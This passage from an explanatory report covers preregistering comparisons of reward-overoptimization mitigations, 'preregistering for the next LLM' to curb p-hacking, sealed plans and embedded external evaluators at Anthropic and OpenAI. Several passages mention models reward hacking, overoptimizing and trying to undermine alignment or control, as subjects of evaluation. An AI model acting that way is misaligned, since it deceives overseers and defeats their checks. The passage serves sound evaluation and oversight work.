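Predicting the size of the difference is more informative. Suppose an ensemble beats a KL penalty by 8 points at 1 billion parameters, 6 at 4 billion and 4 at 16 billion. If the lead keeps falling by 2 points each time the model quadruples in size, it will be 2 points at 64 billion. With the same spread between runs and number of seeds as in the previous section's plan, the 95% forecast interval for the measured lead is −1.6 to 5.6 points. If the researchers run each method only once at the largest size, the interval widens to −4.3 to 8.3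 points, and almost any plausible result would fit the forecast.

A single pair of large runs, one with each method, is more useful if two sides predict different results. Suppose supporters of the ensemble predict a lead of 6 points at 64 billion parameters and sceptics predict none. A measured lead of 6 points would be about nine times as probable under the supporters' prediction as under the sceptics'. A measured lead of 3 points would favour neither side.

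The plan also has to specify how each method's settings will change with model size. Otherwise the losing side can blame a learning rate or KL coefficient that suited only the small models. The teams could retune the settings at every size or preregister a formula for predicting the best ones.

The same approach works for longer training. Researchers can fit a curve to the first half of each run, register the gold reward they expect at the end, and then finish the run. Because overoptimization can lower gold reward, the curve has to allow for a decline, and the first half has to be long enough to estimate it.

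### Registering for the next model

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes another design for research that uses language models to label data. In such research, people can p-hack by trying many prompts until one gives the result they want. Under the proposal, researchers develop the procedure on current models, register it with a list of eligible future models, and run it on the first eligible model to come out. They can't adjust the prompt to suit that model because it doesn't exist yet when they register.

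They tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether AI had written peer reviews from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available. In the other, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day should have fewer about half the time. They ran eleven combinations of prompts and settings on up to 20 models. A false result counted as a successful hack if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

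In the review task, 17 of 23 hacks (74%) failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 (73%) in the diary task. Thomas and colleagues then registered their own test, and 6 of 7 hacks failed on the first eligible model, Grok 4.20. Genuine effects in the diary task held up about as often on the next model as in a repeat on the same model.

The diary figure is less striking than it looks. Each model judged 100 pairs of days, and random choices would favor the second day at least 53 times in about 31% of such tests. If every hack were a lucky result, about 69% would fail when the test was repeated. Much of the protection may therefore come from having to repeat the test rather than from differences between models. Commitment still matters, because four of the six later models had at least one combination that produced a false result, and a researcher who waited for a newer model could search for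 one.

For training methods, the plan could specify the first model released after registration that has public weights and 3 to 10 billion parameters and belongs to one of four listed families. A team then couldn't run the comparison in secret beforehand and register the result as a prediction. The comparison would also test whether the settings work on a model that nobody had used to choose them.

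Repeating the comparison on a newly released model can't correct a weak baseline or a biased judge, because the team would use both again. The new model also may not be larger or closer to the frontier. If the ranking changes, the cause could be the new model's size, its data or its earlier training, and a test on one model can't show which. The developer may already have trained the model to avoid the exploit under study, so the preregistered plan needs a rule for models that show no overoptimization. Without that rule, a team could dismiss a model as unsuitable because it disliked the results, then wait for another.

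Thomas and colleagues waited a median of about 10 days for a new model, but they only had to prompt models through an online service. Comparing mitigations requires training the model. Outsiders can do this when a company releases the weights, but for most frontier models they need the company's help.

### Why laboratories might refuse

If each of the 68 runs in the invented plan took 100,000 GPU-hours, the total would be 6.8 million GPU-hours, or about $23 million at the plan's price of $3.40 per GPU-hour. Running each of two methods once would cost about $680,000 but give much weaker evidence. A laboratory could save compute by starting both methods from a late checkpoint, with the drawbacks described in the previous section.

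Another obstacle is that laboratories continually improve their training recipes and may not want to keep one unchanged while they repeat runs for a comparison. Secrecy may be harder to overcome, since a useful plan describes the model, rewards and compute. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material that the company can't publish.

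A sealed registration would address part of the secrecy problem. The laboratory could deposit its full plan with a registry, which would record the date and keep the text private until an agreed time. Thomas and colleagues note that OSF already requires registrations to become public after an embargo. The laboratory could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the document. Anyone could later check that the released plan produces the same code, so the laboratory couldn't change the plan unnoticed.

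However, a laboratory could register a hash of its plan and never release the plan itself. It could also seal five plans and reveal only the one that succeeded. The registry should therefore publish the number of sealed plans and set a release date that the laboratory can't postpone. Some details might still be too sensitive to publish by that date, so someone outside the laboratory would have to check them.

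### Outside evaluators inside laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI made commitments in September 2026 that could allow such checks. Anthropic promised access for independent evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same. Both companies have since started providing it, on different terms.

In October, Anthropic announced it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says the researchers received company laptops and office space. Anthropic can't block their reports. It can ask them to remove certain kinds of information, including details of model architecture, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. These terms differ considerably from those in June, when METR (2026) evaluated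 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these organizations can receive model checkpoints, source code and training data when needed for an evaluation.

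| Organization | Work at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them |
| Goodfire | Analyses models during training |
| METR | Assesses alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment evaluations |

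Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its review will cover how well those evaluations detect reward hacking.

Critics say these terms fall short of Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that the assessors have narrow assignments and no access to internal Slack messages, and that only two of the organizations seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't provide the promised employee-level access.

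Limited access could still be enough for a registered comparison. Evaluators could hold the sealed plan and the private test prompts, count every run, and check that the laboratory hadn't dropped an unfavourable one. They could then publish the difference between methods, its uncertainty and any deviations without revealing the architecture. They would need access during training, because they couldn't tell from the final model which runs the laboratory had discarded. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also argues against relying on tests of the final checkpoint, because serious problems can arise much earlier.

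The work announced so far consists mainly of examining OpenAI's models, training and safeguards rather than comparing rival training methods. METR may find reward hacking in the largest run, but to learn whether another mitigation would have reduced it, OpenAI would have to train a second model that differed only in the mitigation.
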